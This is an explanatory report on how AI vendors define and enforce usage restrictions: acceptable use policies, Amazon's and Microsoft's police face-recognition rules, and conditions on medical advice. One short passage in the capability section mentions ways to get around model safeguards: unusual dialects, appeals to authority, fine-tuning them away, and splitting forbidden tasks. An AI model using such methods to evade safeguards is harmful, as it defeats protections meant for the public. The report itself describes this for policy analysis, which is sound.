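# How AI vendors define what a usage restriction covers when the model is general purpose

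## What a usage restriction is and where its line can run

A usage restriction is a binding rule, set by the vendor of an AI model, that limits who may use the model or what they may use it for. Vendors collect most of these rules in an acceptable use policy, a document that lists forbidden uses and uses allowed only on conditions. Libraries, schools and web hosts wrote such policies for their computers and networks long before AI companies did. Such a policy is harder to write for a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many unrelated tasks, because the model's function alone does not show what it is for. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, each sell the same text-in, text-out service to hospitals, schools, armies and, unknowingly, fraudsters.

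A call centre, a newspaper and an intelligence agency might each ask a model to sort 10,000 transcripts of telephone calls by topic. The call centre might want to know why its customers ring, the newspaper might want to find material in leaked recordings, and the agency might want to decide which intercepted calls its analysts should read first. In each case the model reads a transcript and returns a label such as "billing" or "travel". Because the task is the same, a vendor that wants to serve the call centre but has doubts about serving the agency needs a rule based on something other than the task.

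### How a list of forbidden uses becomes binding

A vendor's list of restrictions binds users only through a contract or licence. A vendor that runs the model on its own computers, or on a cloud company's, uses its terms of service. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* incorporate its usage policy by reference, so a business accepts the policy when it accepts the terms, either by consenting online or by starting to use the service. The developer of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines, may have no service to attach terms to, but can write the restrictions into the licence, as Meta did with Llama 2. Of the 30 developers' policies that Klyman (2024) examined in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, 15 were part of terms of service, ten were separate documents and five were part of a licence.

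Developers also publish model cards, which describe a model and state its intended and "out-of-scope" uses. These statements resemble usage restrictions but don't bind anyone. Microsoft's card for Phi-2, for instance, put production use without prior evaluation out of scope. But Microsoft released Phi-2 under the MIT licence, which doesn't restrict use, so a company that ignored the card broke no agreement.

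A model behaviour policy governs what the model does, while an acceptable use policy governs what the user does. Developers implement a model behaviour policy by training the model to refuse certain requests, or by running a safety classifier, a separate model that screens requests or answers for forbidden content. The two policies overlap only partly. Klyman points out that many developers train their models to be polite without forbidding anyone to produce rude text. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* warns that a user who runs into a block has not necessarily broken a rule. Getting an answer doesn't mean the use is permitted either, since the model will sort the agency's transcripts as well as the call centre's, whatever the agency agreed to.

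### What 30 developers forbade in 2024

Klyman's survey remains the most detailed count of what these policies contain, though its data date from April 2024. Klyman read each policy line by line and listed every distinct forbidden use, taking the categories from the policies rather than from an existing list of AI harms. Klyman merged different verbs for the same thing, so a ban on "generating, promoting, or further distributing spam" became "spam". Klyman then checked every line again against the full list and marked a policy as covering a category only where the wording was nearly identical. The resulting grid records whether each of 30 developers has each of 127 restrictions.

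The number of restrictions varied widely between developers. Anthropic had 69 of the 127 restrictions, while OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere had 46 each. Together, an American company, and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates had the fewest, with seven and six. Misinformation and harassment were the most common subjects, each covered by 26 policies. Only seven policies mentioned weapons: those of the Allen Institute for AI, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and Stability AI. Seven policies mentioned surveillance.

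The number of restrictions a developer lists is a poor guide to how strict it is. All 30 developers also banned content that breaks the law, so even a six-item policy prohibits a lot. Developers of open-weight models listed more restrictions on average (24.5) than developers of closed ones (20), although they have far fewer ways to enforce them. One explanation Klyman offers is that a ban has little downside for a developer that cannot enforce it.

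The wording of usage restrictions matters more than their number. Google forbade "tracking or monitoring people without their consent", while the Allen Institute for AI singled out "military surveillance". Google's phrase covers an agency that follows particular callers, and arguably a newspaper that does the same. The Allen Institute's phrase covers the agency only if its work counts as military.

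Several of the policies have changed since. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, dates Anthropic's current text to November 12, 2026 on its page *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. In 2024 Anthropic was among nine developers that explicitly banned political content such as campaigning and lobbying. In 2025 it revised its policy to allow what its *Usage Policy Update* calls "legitimate political discourse", and its current rules on politics target deception, voter suppression and disruption of elections. Anthropic also now says that it excludes no industry as such, provided that the use complies with its policy.

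OpenAI deleted a line against "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, shortly before Klyman collected the data. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid national security, law enforcement and intelligence uses unless OpenAI has reviewed and approved them. In July 2024, Meta began allowing users of Llama 3.1 to do distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, which its earlier licence had prohibited.

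A smaller comparison suggests that only a minority of vendors addressed weapons and surveillance in their terms even in late 2025. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) sorts the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI, collected that November, into 15 broad categories. In its table, only Anthropic and OpenAI have rules under "weapons" or under the heading that covers surveillance and law enforcement. Google still had its clause on tracking people without consent, which the paper mentions in its text but does not count in the table. The result evidently depends on how the coder draws the categories, and the 2025 figures cannot serve as an update of Klyman's.

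### Who has a contract with whom, and who can read the text

The company that writes the policy often has no direct dealings with the person who types the request. Suppose the call centre uses a transcript-sorting program from a software firm, and the firm gets access to Claude through Amazon Bedrock, the model service of Amazon Web Services (AWS). Anthropic is then the developer, and AWS is the cloud host, a cloud company that sells access to its own or other developers' models under its own terms. The software firm is the application builder, and the call centre's staff are the end users. There may also be a reseller, a party that passes on access to the model with or without the developer's permission, at any point between the developer and the end users.

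The software firm has agreements with both companies above it. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic is the seller of Claude on Bedrock, and whoever uses the model accepts both Anthropic's commercial terms and AWS's. But AWS is the seller of the Qwen models on the service, which the Chinese company Alibaba developed, and it refers customers to the licence for each one.

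The call centre, at the far end, has its contract with the software firm. Anthropic says its policy covers end users too, but it reaches them mainly through the firm, which is responsible for all activity under its account and must defend Anthropic against third-party claims arising from forbidden uses. The OpenAI customer terms available from Carahsoft, a reseller to the US government, similarly bar the customer from permitting violations by its end users.

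Knowledge of how the model is used is distributed along the chain differently from obligations. The end user knows where the recordings came from and what the labels are for. The application builder can usually read the transcripts, if it has designed its program that way, and may know the client's business. What the cloud host can read depends on the model. AWS's *Data retention* guide explains that AWS keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days for three recent models, Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and that AWS staff may review this data, because the developer requires human review as a condition of access. AWS keeps nothing for the older Claude Opus 4.8.

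AWS does not show the text to Anthropic in either case. Service terms that ConductAtlas quotes let AWS tell a developer about a customer's use of its model, but not share the customer's content. So on Bedrock, Anthropic cannot read the transcripts, and AWS, which can, applies Anthropic's rule. Anthropic does the monitoring on its own service. If the agency runs an open-weight model on its own machines, neither the model's developer nor a cloud provider sees anything.

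### Four places to draw the line

A vendor can attach a restriction to the service, to the customer, to the purpose or to the skill. Each choice demands different knowledge.

| Where the line runs | What the vendor must know | The three senders of transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| API | Which service, feature or plan the request came through | Look alike, unless each has a plan of its own |
| Customer | Who the customer is, where it is and who owns it | Differ, if each buys under its own name |
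| Use case | Where the calls came from and what happens to the labels | Differ, but mostly in facts the vendor cannot see |
| Capability | What the request asks for and what the answer contains | Look alike, since all three want topic labels |

An API-level restriction is a rule attached to a named service, endpoint, feature or subscription plan. An API (application programming interface) is the channel through which one program sends requests to another, and an endpoint is an address on it. In 2024, the Israeli developer AI21 Labs barred customers of its AI21 Studio service from automatically posting output to public sites where more than 100 people might see it. Anthropic forbids services that route other people's requests through a consumer subscription. Klyman, in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, an earlier web post with the same title as the survey, treats API policies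 as a separate type of document because they concern what a user does through the interface, not the content it returns.

A vendor can often apply such a rule from its own records, since it knows which endpoint and plan a request used, but these have little to do with the request's purpose. If Anthropic closed a bulk-processing endpoint to keep the agency out, it would also lose the call centre and the newspaper, and the agency could still send its transcripts one at a time through another endpoint. A separate government plan would help only with agencies that sign up for it.

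A customer-level restriction depends on who the customer is, where it is or who owns it. Alibaba's licence for its Qwen-VL model restricts use by firms with more than 100 million users, whatever they want the model for. To apply such a restriction, the vendor needs proof of identity and sometimes of ownership. Anthropic's terms oblige customers to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify who they are and how they use the service. This line separates the three senders most clearly of the four, because a vendor that refuses intelligence agencies can serve the call centre and the newspaper without reading any transcripts.

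A restriction based on the customer's identity also blocks an agency that only wants to sort calls to its own recruitment hotline. And it misses an agency that hires a contractor, because the account is in the contractor's name. The problem grows with each company between the developer and the end user. A developer that checks its direct customers carefully may have verified a software firm but know nothing about that firm's clients. OpenAI now partly addresses this by requiring prior approval for platforms that give third parties direct access to its models, but firms that only build a product on a model do not need that approval.

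A use-case-level restriction depends on the purpose the model serves, whoever the customer is. This comes closest to what people usually object to, but it requires the vendor to know a lot about each use. Anthropic's surveillance clause, for example, forbids users to target or track people without their consent by monitoring, among other things, their communications, including "through analysis of previously collected data". Old transcripts are previously collected data, so analysing them can fall under the clause. Anthropic exempts analysis that people have agreed to, aggregated or anonymised analysis, and journalism, as long as nobody uses them for the forbidden purposes. To apply the clause, a vendor would have to know, for example, whether people consented and what the analysis is for.

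The call centre's use is allowed if its callers agreed to the analysis, and probably also if it only counts topics. The newspaper's use is allowed as journalism, unless it uses the labels to look for a particular person. The agency's use is harder to judge. A tally of topics across 10,000 calls looks like aggregated analysis, but it becomes a step in tracking callers if an analyst then uses the label "travel" to choose which ones to follow. That breach happens on the agency's own systems after the model has answered, so Anthropic could miss it even if it read every transcript.

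OpenAI's approval rule avoids some of this by making the agency explain its purpose before it starts. The rule covers all intelligence purposes, so the agency has to apply even for the harmless tally, and OpenAI's decision depends on the agency describing its purpose honestly. OpenAI used to require all developers to register their applications and wait for approval. It dropped the wait in October 2022 and the registration in November, and turned to a mixture of automated and manual monitoring. OpenAI gave no reason in its changelog, but the work of reviewing every application was presumably part of it. Monitoring covers far more customers, but the vendor sees their requests without learning their purposes.

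A capability-level restriction limits a kind of skill or output. The vendor enforces it in the model, with filters, or by limiting access. The vendor needs only the request and the answer, so it can act immediately without knowing the customer. This works best where the skill itself is dangerous. For example, Anthropic forbids work on making biological agents more lethal or transmissible, and the sender's business matters little for such a request. Sorting transcripts is not dangerous in itself, and a model that could not label a call by topic would be useless to the call centre and to most other customers.

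When attackers and defenders use the same skill, a capability block stops both. It can also fail to prevent misuse. Klyman cites research in which unusual dialects or appeals to authority in a prompt got a model to produce forbidden content despite its safeguards, and other work in which fine-tuning (further training an existing model on chosen examples to change its behaviour) removed the safeguards. A user can also split a forbidden task into pieces that each look ordinary.

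In practice, vendors combine limits based on capability, customer and use. Anthropic blocks some hacking and biology work by default but lets customers apply for adjusted safeguards, so the restriction depends on both the capability and the customer. OpenAI may grant exceptions that hold only for one approved partner, one use and stated conditions. Anthropic may write contracts for government customers that fit the restrictions to their "public mission and legal authorities". An intelligence agency may therefore work under rules that differ from the published ones and that the public usually cannot read.

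### Means of enforcement

Model refusals and safety classifiers act on the text within seconds. They suit capability-level rules but do little to enforce the others, since the agency's transcripts need not contain anything forbidden. To enforce those, vendors have to look beyond the single request. In an account review, staff or software examine a customer's pattern of use and may ask the customer to explain it. AWS, as host, reserves a similar right in its service terms, which require customers to supply the information it reasonably requests to verify compliance.

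If the vendor is not satisfied, it can warn the customer, slow the account down, suspend it or close it. Anthropic's commercial terms allow suspension as soon as the company "reasonably believes" that a customer or one of its users is breaking the policy. Ending the contract for a material breach takes 30 days' notice, during which the customer can fix the breach. These terms make it easier to act quickly on thin evidence, which is perhaps unavoidable when the vendor can see so little of the customer's purpose.

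Legal action is the slowest way to enforce a usage restriction. Under Anthropic's terms, disputes go to private arbitration in San Francisco or Dublin, but either side can still seek equitable relief, such as a court order to stop a breach. The law is unsettled on how far courts would uphold the restrictions.

Outsiders know little about how often vendors use any of these means, and they can't infer it from the length of a vendor's list of restrictions. Of the 14 developers whose transparency reports Klyman cites, ten gave some general information on enforcement and eight disclosed whether users can appeal. Google reported that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy.

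## Face recognition for the police at Amazon and Microsoft

In verification, face recognition software compares one face with another, as when a bank checks a selfie against a passport photograph. In identification, it searches for a face among many, as when a detective compares a still from a security camera with a file of arrest photographs. Amazon and Microsoft both built these functions into dedicated services with separate commands for separate tasks, so they could block one command and leave the others open. This made police face recognition easier to restrict than most uses. Amazon's rule still led to a dispute over the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), and Microsoft had to write new rules once general-purpose models could read images.

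### Amazon's pause

Rekognition is an AWS service that customers use to label objects in images and video, screen out unwanted content, and find or compare faces. Police use of it drew protests well before 2020. According to FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool*, Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with mugshots in a 2018 test by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Researchers Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini found that it misclassified the gender of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. Amazon defended the product, arguing that the answer to false matches is a suitable similarity threshold, the score above which the software reports a match.

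On June 10, 2020, weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on "police use" of its face recognition technology. The two-paragraph announcement, *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*, did not define "police" or mention criminal investigations. Amazon hoped that the year would give Congress time to pass rules, and it said that groups such as Thorn could keep using Rekognition to find trafficking victims and missing children.

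Amazon added the binding wording to its service terms about two weeks later. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* compared archived copies of the terms. The moratorium was missing from the June 24 copy but appeared in copies from June 26 onwards, which limited it to criminal investigations. In May 2021 Amazon extended the pause indefinitely, without explaining why.

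The clause is still in AWS's service terms of May 11, 2026. It covers only "face comparison", not object labels, nudity filters or face detection, which Amazon markets as a separate function. It applies to "police departments", a term AWS does not define, and only to their criminal investigations, so a department could presumably still compare faces to control entry to its own building. The clause also exempts comparisons that help "identify or locate missing persons". As written, this exemption covers a search for an abducted child, even though that search is also a criminal investigation.

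Amazon restricted use by API, customer and use case, and the pause applies only to uses that meet all three conditions. Each condition makes the rule more precise and narrower, so the pause covers a good deal less than "police use", the phrase in the announcement.

The word "police" is harder to interpret because a neighbouring section of the terms sets conditions for any "Law Enforcement Agency" that uses face comparison in criminal investigations. It defines such an agency as a government body whose main job is criminal investigation, apprehension and prosecution. A trained person must examine the evidence independently before anyone acts on a match that could affect civil liberties. The agency must train its staff and publicly describe how it uses face recognition. It may not keep a particular person under sustained surveillance without independent review, such as a warrant, except in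 an emergency that threatens death or serious harm.

If the pause covered every law enforcement agency, these conditions would apply to almost nothing. They may be left over from before the pause, since Amazon's 2022 proxy statement dates the review that produced its law enforcement terms to early 2020. Or AWS may regard "police departments" as a narrower group and allow other law enforcement agencies to compare faces if they meet the conditions. The second explanation seems more likely, because AWS has kept the pause and the conditions side by side for six years and refers agencies to an FBI statement as a model of public disclosure.

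### Project Tyr

In January 2024 FedScoop noticed that the Justice Department had added "Amazon Rekognition – AWS – Project Tyr" to its public inventory of AI uses. The FBI was in the "initiation" phase of customising Rekognition to find "nudity, weapons, explosives, and other identifying information" in lawfully acquired images and videos. The entry did not mention face recognition. The FBI and AWS had not yet decided where the training data would come from or which AI techniques the project would use.

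Amazon replied that it was "false" to suggest it had relaxed the moratorium. It pointed out that many Rekognition features do not analyse or compare faces, and said that nothing in the disclosure indicated a breach. This defence depends on which feature was used. It fits most of the entry, since finding a gun in a photograph requires no face comparison, but "other identifying information" is vaguer and could include faces. Computer Weekly explained that Rekognition has separate commands for labelling objects and analysing faces, each with its own permission. Amazon or the FBI could have settled the question by naming the commands the project used, but neither did.

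Amazon also didn't say which customers the pause covers. Computer Weekly asked whether it covers federal agencies, whether Amazon had limited the FBI's access to the face functions, and whether local police could use them through the FBI. Amazon's spokesperson repeated the statement and pointed to the service terms. The FBI isn't a police department in the ordinary sense of the term, so even proof that it had compared faces might not have shown a breach of the clause.

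Critics held Amazon to the broader promise. Matt Cagle of the ACLU of Northern California told FedScoop that any provision of Rekognition to the Justice Department would raise "serious questions" about whether Amazon had broken its commitment and engaged in deception. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York privacy group, went further and called Project Tyr a "flagrant violation" of Amazon's own policy (S.T.O.P., 2024). That claim went beyond the evidence, because nobody had shown that the FBI was comparing faces. But the suspicion was reasonable, because the news site NextGov had reported in 2019 that the FBI was piloting Rekognition's face matching on surveillance video, and the Justice Department would not tell FedScoop whether Project Tyr was the same project.

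Caitlin Seeley George of the campaign group Fight for the Future argued that a company that writes its own restriction also decides what the restriction means and can change its mind at any point. Her argument doesn't depend on what the FBI did.

Charles Forrest, a former Amazon employee, alleged in employment proceedings that the UK's Police National Database had run Rekognition against millions of mugshots. Biometric Update had not verified the documents when it published *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition* (June 2024), and AWS denied breaching the moratorium. The clause names no country, and the reported denial did not rely on the police being British. If the allegation is true, the customer was the police and the feature was the one the clause covers, so Amazon would have much less room to argue about wording than it had over the FBI.

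### Microsoft's approval scheme

Microsoft made its own promise a day after Amazon. According to its *Transparency note*, the company promised on June 11, 2020 not to sell face recognition to US police departments until there was strong regulation "grounded in human rights". It did not limit the promise to criminal investigations.

Two years later, on June 21, 2022, Microsoft began requiring new customers to apply before using face recognition in three Azure cloud products: Face API, Computer Vision and Video Indexer. The scheme, called Limited Access, applied to every kind of customer. Existing customers had a year to apply and get approval for their stated uses, and those without approval lost access from June 30, 2023.

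According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for Facial Recognition* (2022), the scheme covered only some commands: Identify and Verify in the Face API, and celebrity recognition in Computer Vision. Anyone could still detect whether a picture contained a face, where it was and whether it was blurred. A company could therefore blur passers-by in street photographs without explaining its purpose to Microsoft, but had to explain it if it wanted to identify them.

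Applicants have to pick their purpose from a list of permitted use cases, and Microsoft accepts only customers who already work directly with its account teams. It may ask them to confirm their details again later. Anyone who sets up a new Face resource must also agree in the Azure portal not to use it by or for a US police department. Microsoft thus uses a separate command to check who the customer is and what it wants. Like OpenAI's approval rule, the scheme still depends on truthful answers.

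In the same announcement, Microsoft retired the features that were supposed to infer emotion, gender, age, smile, hair and make-up from a face. Its reasons were that people do not agree on what an "emotion" is, that the link between expression and feeling varies between regions and groups, and that customers could use such labels to discriminate. It kept the features for controlled uses such as Seeing AI, its accessibility app. Each attribute was a separate output of the service, so Microsoft could enforce the decision completely by no longer returning those outputs.

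### When general-purpose models learned to read images

By 2024 Microsoft was also selling OpenAI's models through its Azure OpenAI Service, including GPT-4 Turbo with Vision, which accepts a picture along with a written question. "What does this sign say?" and "Who is this man?" go through the same endpoint. Microsoft can train or filter a model to refuse the second question, which is a capability-level restriction, but there is no separate Identify command to lock. It also cannot remove emotion recognition as it did from the Face API, because a model that can describe a photograph can also describe a facial expression. Microsoft therefore had to rely on written prohibitions for much of what it could previously disable.

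Microsoft's first wording prohibited any user, including state and local police in the United States, from identifying or verifying people through media containing their faces. In May 2024 Microsoft added two rules. One barred face recognition "by or for a police department in the United States", and the other barred police anywhere in the world from using live face recognition on mobile cameras to identify people "in the wild". Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition* described the change as a clarification of the existing police ban. Read literally, the new rules prohibited little that the first wording had not already covered.

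This version of Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* also allowed facial identification for company-approved media, entertainment and accessibility uses, although the next line repeated the ban without exception. The two police rules had no exception either, so a police force could not argue that one of the approved uses covered it.

The rule on mobile cameras resembles an earlier decision by Microsoft. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reports that a California police department wanted live face recognition on body-worn cameras and dash cams for officers on patrol, and that Microsoft refused because it considered the use "premature". The code names the same two kinds of camera and the same setting, so Microsoft seems to have turned a decision about one customer into a rule for all of them.

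### The current code, clause by clause

In February 2025 Microsoft merged its separate codes of conduct for generative AI, the Face API and synthetic speech into a single code, which it revised that April. This code now covers both a dedicated face service and a general-purpose model.

| Clause | Whom it binds | What it forbids | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Every customer | Identifying or verifying people by face, voice or other physical or behavioural traits | Microsoft has approved the customer for modified content filtering or abuse monitoring |
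| Consent | Every customer | Ongoing surveillance, persistent tracking, and identification in real time or nearly so | The person has validly consented |
| US police | Anyone acting as, or for, a state or local police department in the United States | Face recognition, including identification and verification | None |
| Mobile cameras | Law enforcement anywhere in the world | Live face recognition of people in uncontrolled settings | None |

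The exception to the identification clause depends on an approval to change Microsoft's filters or monitoring, rather than an approval to identify people. Read literally, the clause would bar an ordinary Face API customer from using the function Microsoft had approved it to use under Limited Access. Microsoft presumably doesn't apply the clause that way, but outsiders cannot tell from the code which approvals count or what they allow.

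The police clause has become narrower in one respect. It referred to "a police department in the United States" in 2024 and now refers to "a state or local police department". As of September 2026, the older phrase remains in Microsoft's Product Terms, the contract for its cloud products, which bar US police departments from using its "Azure Facial Recognition Services". The Product Terms could therefore bar a federal force such as the US Capitol Police from using the dedicated service, while the code's police clause could fail to cover that force's use of a general-purpose model.

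### Edge cases

Amazon's pause probably doesn't cover an agency like the FBI, and Microsoft's clause on state and local police clearly doesn't. On Azure, the FBI still needs approval to identify anyone by face, and it may not use live recognition on body cameras at all. Unlike a city police force, the FBI can get approval without Microsoft changing its code of conduct.

Suppose a city police force hires an analytics firm to match faces for it. Microsoft's restriction covers use "by or for" the police, so it applies even if the account is in the firm's name. Amazon's clause covers use "by" police departments, which leaves this case unclear. A strict reader could say that the firm is the user and the pause does not apply, while Amazon could answer that the police are using the feature through the firm. Microsoft's wording is clearly better here, but Microsoft can enforce it only if it learns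 who the firm's client is.

The mobile-camera clause does not cover fixed street cameras, but the consent clause still restricts their use for live identification. It forbids any customer from identifying people in real time without their valid consent, which a police force can hardly get from everyone who walks past. Biometric Update inferred in 2024 that police outside the United States might have more options than American police, but live identification with fixed cameras was unlikely to be one of them, because a version of the consent clause was already in that year's code.

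Under Microsoft's terms, using a still photograph instead of live video can change which restrictions apply. If a detective in Lyon compares a week-old security camera image with a set of mugshots, the search is neither live nor, taken alone, ongoing surveillance. Only the identification clause prohibits it, and Microsoft can lift that clause. A detective in Chicago who makes the same search breaks the police clause, and no approval can exempt a customer from it. Amazon's pause treats stills and live video alike, because it depends on the comparison and its purpose.

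The hardest case is a request that names nobody, as when the Chicago detective uploads the still to a general-purpose model and asks it to describe the man's face. The code expressly allows descriptions of age range, hair colour and mouth position, so the model may answer that he is between 35 and 45, with dark hair and an open mouth. The code prohibits inferring his race, nationality or exact age, and another clause prohibits describing him as looking angry. Law enforcement under judicial oversight may lawfully infer "sensitive information" without consent, but the wording leaves it unclear whether this exception also lifts the ban on inferring race.

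The police clause may still forbid the description, depending on what "facial recognition purposes" means. The code defines the phrase only as including identification and verification. Microsoft could argue that describing the man in order to find him is such a purpose, but the request doesn't show that the detective wants the description for that. Asking whether two photographs show the same man is plainly verification, even if no name appears. Reading a name off the man's badge would identify him without using his face. Amazon's pause does not cover the description, because describing one face does not compare it with another.

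### Enforcement, and the position in 2026

Both companies reserve the right to cut off customers who break these rules. Amazon told shareholders in 2022 that it would suspend or end access to Rekognition for violations. According to CRN's *AWS Bans Cops From Using Rekognition For One Year*, Andy Jassy, who ran AWS in 2020, said most police departments followed Amazon's guidance. When they didn't, he said, "we have conversations", and AWS would refuse service to those it found irresponsible. Microsoft's Product Terms allow immediate suspension. Neither company appears to have publicly named a police customer it cut off. The refusal in California concerned a proposed use.

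Microsoft's approval scheme is the stronger of the two arrangements because Microsoft checks customers before they start. In November 2026, The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims* reported on a *Guardian* investigation, based on leaked documents and military sources, into the Israeli military's use of Rekognition. An AWS spokesperson replied that the company has no "visibility" into the workloads customers run in its cloud. The pause on police use did not apply to an army. But if AWS cannot see what customers are doing, it also cannot tell whether police are using Rekognition for a murder inquiry or to search for a missing person.

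AWS's contract gives it more access than that reply suggests. Unless a customer opts out, AWS may store the images the customer sends to Rekognition and use them to improve the service. But using images this way does not reveal why the customer submitted them, and whether Amazon's pause applies depends on that purpose.

Both restrictions remained in force in 2026. A May copy of Microsoft's *What is the Azure Face service?* still limits the service to approved customers whom Microsoft manages directly. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) records that since June the contract has expressly applied the code of conduct to other companies' models on Azure, so a police contractor cannot avoid the face clauses by choosing another developer's general-purpose model there. An update in May added terms on the use of automated classifiers for AI services.

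Amazon's one-year pause was meant to give Congress time to pass a law, but Congress has not done so. *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (Kimery, 2026) reports that in September 2026 lawmakers again proposed requiring federal agencies to have explicit authorisation from Congress for biometric systems. That would put the FBI's use of face recognition under a public rule, regardless of how Amazon defines "police departments".

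## Medical advice and other high-stakes uses allowed on conditions

Amazon and Microsoft could block police from using face comparison because it had its own command. A question about chest pain, however, goes through the same endpoint as a request for a recipe, and most vendors want their models to keep answering such questions. They therefore allow medical advice on conditions, usually that a qualified person reviews the output and that the people affected know AI was involved.

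Suppose a clinic has a model draft replies to patients who ask about their test results. If a doctor checks each draft and the clinic tells patients that a model drafts the replies, it meets both conditions. If it sends the drafts unread, it breaks the first condition. The vendor receives the same requests and returns the same answers either way, so it cannot tell from them whether the clinic meets the conditions.

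### What Anthropic and OpenAI require

Anthropic's conditions apply to "High-risk AI Recommendations" about individuals in 11 areas: law, medicine, finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, access to healthcare, public benefits, and legal status. A qualified person with authority to change the recommendation must "meaningfully review" it before anyone passes it on as advice or acts on it. To qualify, the reviewer needs the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, and a licence where the law requires one. The reviewer remains responsible for the result. The customer must also clearly tell the person concerned that AI produced the recommendation, but does not have to name Claude.

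Human review is not required when a customer uses Claude to explain how a treatment works in general, or to help a patient understand a diagnosis that a doctor has already given. Internal summaries and analysis are also exempt, as long as they are not the recommendation itself. An insurer may let Claude approve a claim in full without human review, but a person must review any decision to refuse it or pay only part of it. That seems sensible, since the insurer loses money if it wrongly pays a claim, but the patient is harmed if it wrongly refuses one.

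Anthropic has changed its description of who must meet these conditions. An archived version of its policy required businesses to have a professional review content before it reached their consumers. In 2025 Anthropic said that the requirements applied to consumer-facing output and not to dealings between businesses. This left out cases such as a software firm selling an employer a tool that ranks job applicants, since both parties are businesses and the applicants never see the output. The current text covers anyone who uses Claude to make such a recommendation, so it covers the employer.

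Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents the changes to the high-risk rules as clarification. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared the old and new policies and found that seven broad categories had become the 11 areas and that automated news content was no longer listed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, warns product teams that customers and in-house lawyers can now hold them to whatever the text spells out, even if Anthropic was already enforcing it.

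OpenAI covers medical advice and other high-stakes uses in two clauses. The first forbids "building or offering AI tools" that give other people "tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. OpenAI does not define appropriate involvement. A doctor who reads every answer would surely count, and one who helped design and test a symptom checker might. The second clause forbids automating "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". Since November 2026 it has covered transactions and submissions as well as decisions, which makes it a better fit for models that fill in and send forms themselves.

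| | Anthropic, high-risk recommendations | OpenAI, licensed advice | OpenAI, high-stakes actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Anyone who uses Claude to make one | Anyone who builds or offers a tool for others | Every user, business or consumer |
| What triggers the rule | Advice or a decision about an individual in one of 11 areas | Tailored advice that needs a licence | A step that materially affects a person's rights, safety or other important interests |
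| Who must be involved | A qualified reviewer who can change the result | A licensed professional, "appropriately" | A human reviewer, with no stated qualifications |
| Must the person affected be told? | Yes | The clause does not require it, but nobody may imply that the AI holds professional credentials | The clause does not require it |

Anthropic's conditions are more demanding, especially on disclosure, and they are hard to enforce. Anthropic used to act only on violations it had learned of, but Rijo points out that it may now act when it suspects one. Breaches of these conditions usually happen in a clinic or a personnel office, so a vendor may never have more than a suspicion.

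### The revision that looked like a ban

An earlier wording of OpenAI's advice clause took effect on October 29, 2025. News outlets soon reported that ChatGPT had stopped answering medical and legal questions. The Post Millennial's *ChatGPT can no longer give health, legal advice* said the chatbot would no longer offer tailored advice in either field. Law360's *OpenAI Sets Policy Against Legal, Medical Advice* was more accurate because it described a limit on what individuals may use the products for, but its opening sentence left out the exception for professionals.

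The clause had been public for weeks and appears in a copy printed from OpenAI's website on October 3. It forbade the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved, and it gave legal and medical advice as examples.

The idea was not new. An older version of OpenAI's policy banned tailored legal or financial advice "without a qualified person reviewing the information". It also banned telling people that they had or did not have a particular health condition, with no exception for reviewed information. In the version that the October text replaced, the section for developers who build on OpenAI's API required legal, medical and financial advice to be reviewed by a qualified professional and to come with a disclosure that AI had helped.

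The October revision merged the separate rules for different products into what OpenAI's changelog calls a "universal set of policies". This moved the advice clause from a list for developers to one for everyone, including ChatGPT consumers. The revision also replaced "review" with the weaker "involvement" and removed the duty to disclose from the clause. These changes slightly loosened the rule for software firms that sold medical or legal tools, which is close to the opposite of what the headlines reported.

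Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's work on health, wrote on X that the reports were untrue, that the terms on medical advice were not new, and that ChatGPT behaved as before. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a client note from the law firm Baker Donelson, also said that people could still ask OpenAI's tools for legal, medical and financial advice.

The mistake was easy to make because "provision of advice" does not specify who provides it. While the rule was in a list for developers, the provider was plainly the developer, whose app gave advice to its customers. Once the rule also applied to consumers, it could be read as a ban on ChatGPT's answers, because when someone alone at home asks ChatGPT about a rash, only ChatGPT could be providing advice. But a usage policy binds users, and the model's answers depend on its training and filters. OpenAI had not changed those, and ChatGPT still answered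 such questions.

Lawyers explained the clause differently. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, such terms help OpenAI, Google and Anthropic protect themselves from claims by shifting liability to users. That would explain why a company might forbid a use that its product still supports. The clause still has a practical effect, though, because a firm that sells an unsupervised legal chatbot built on OpenAI's models can lose access to them.

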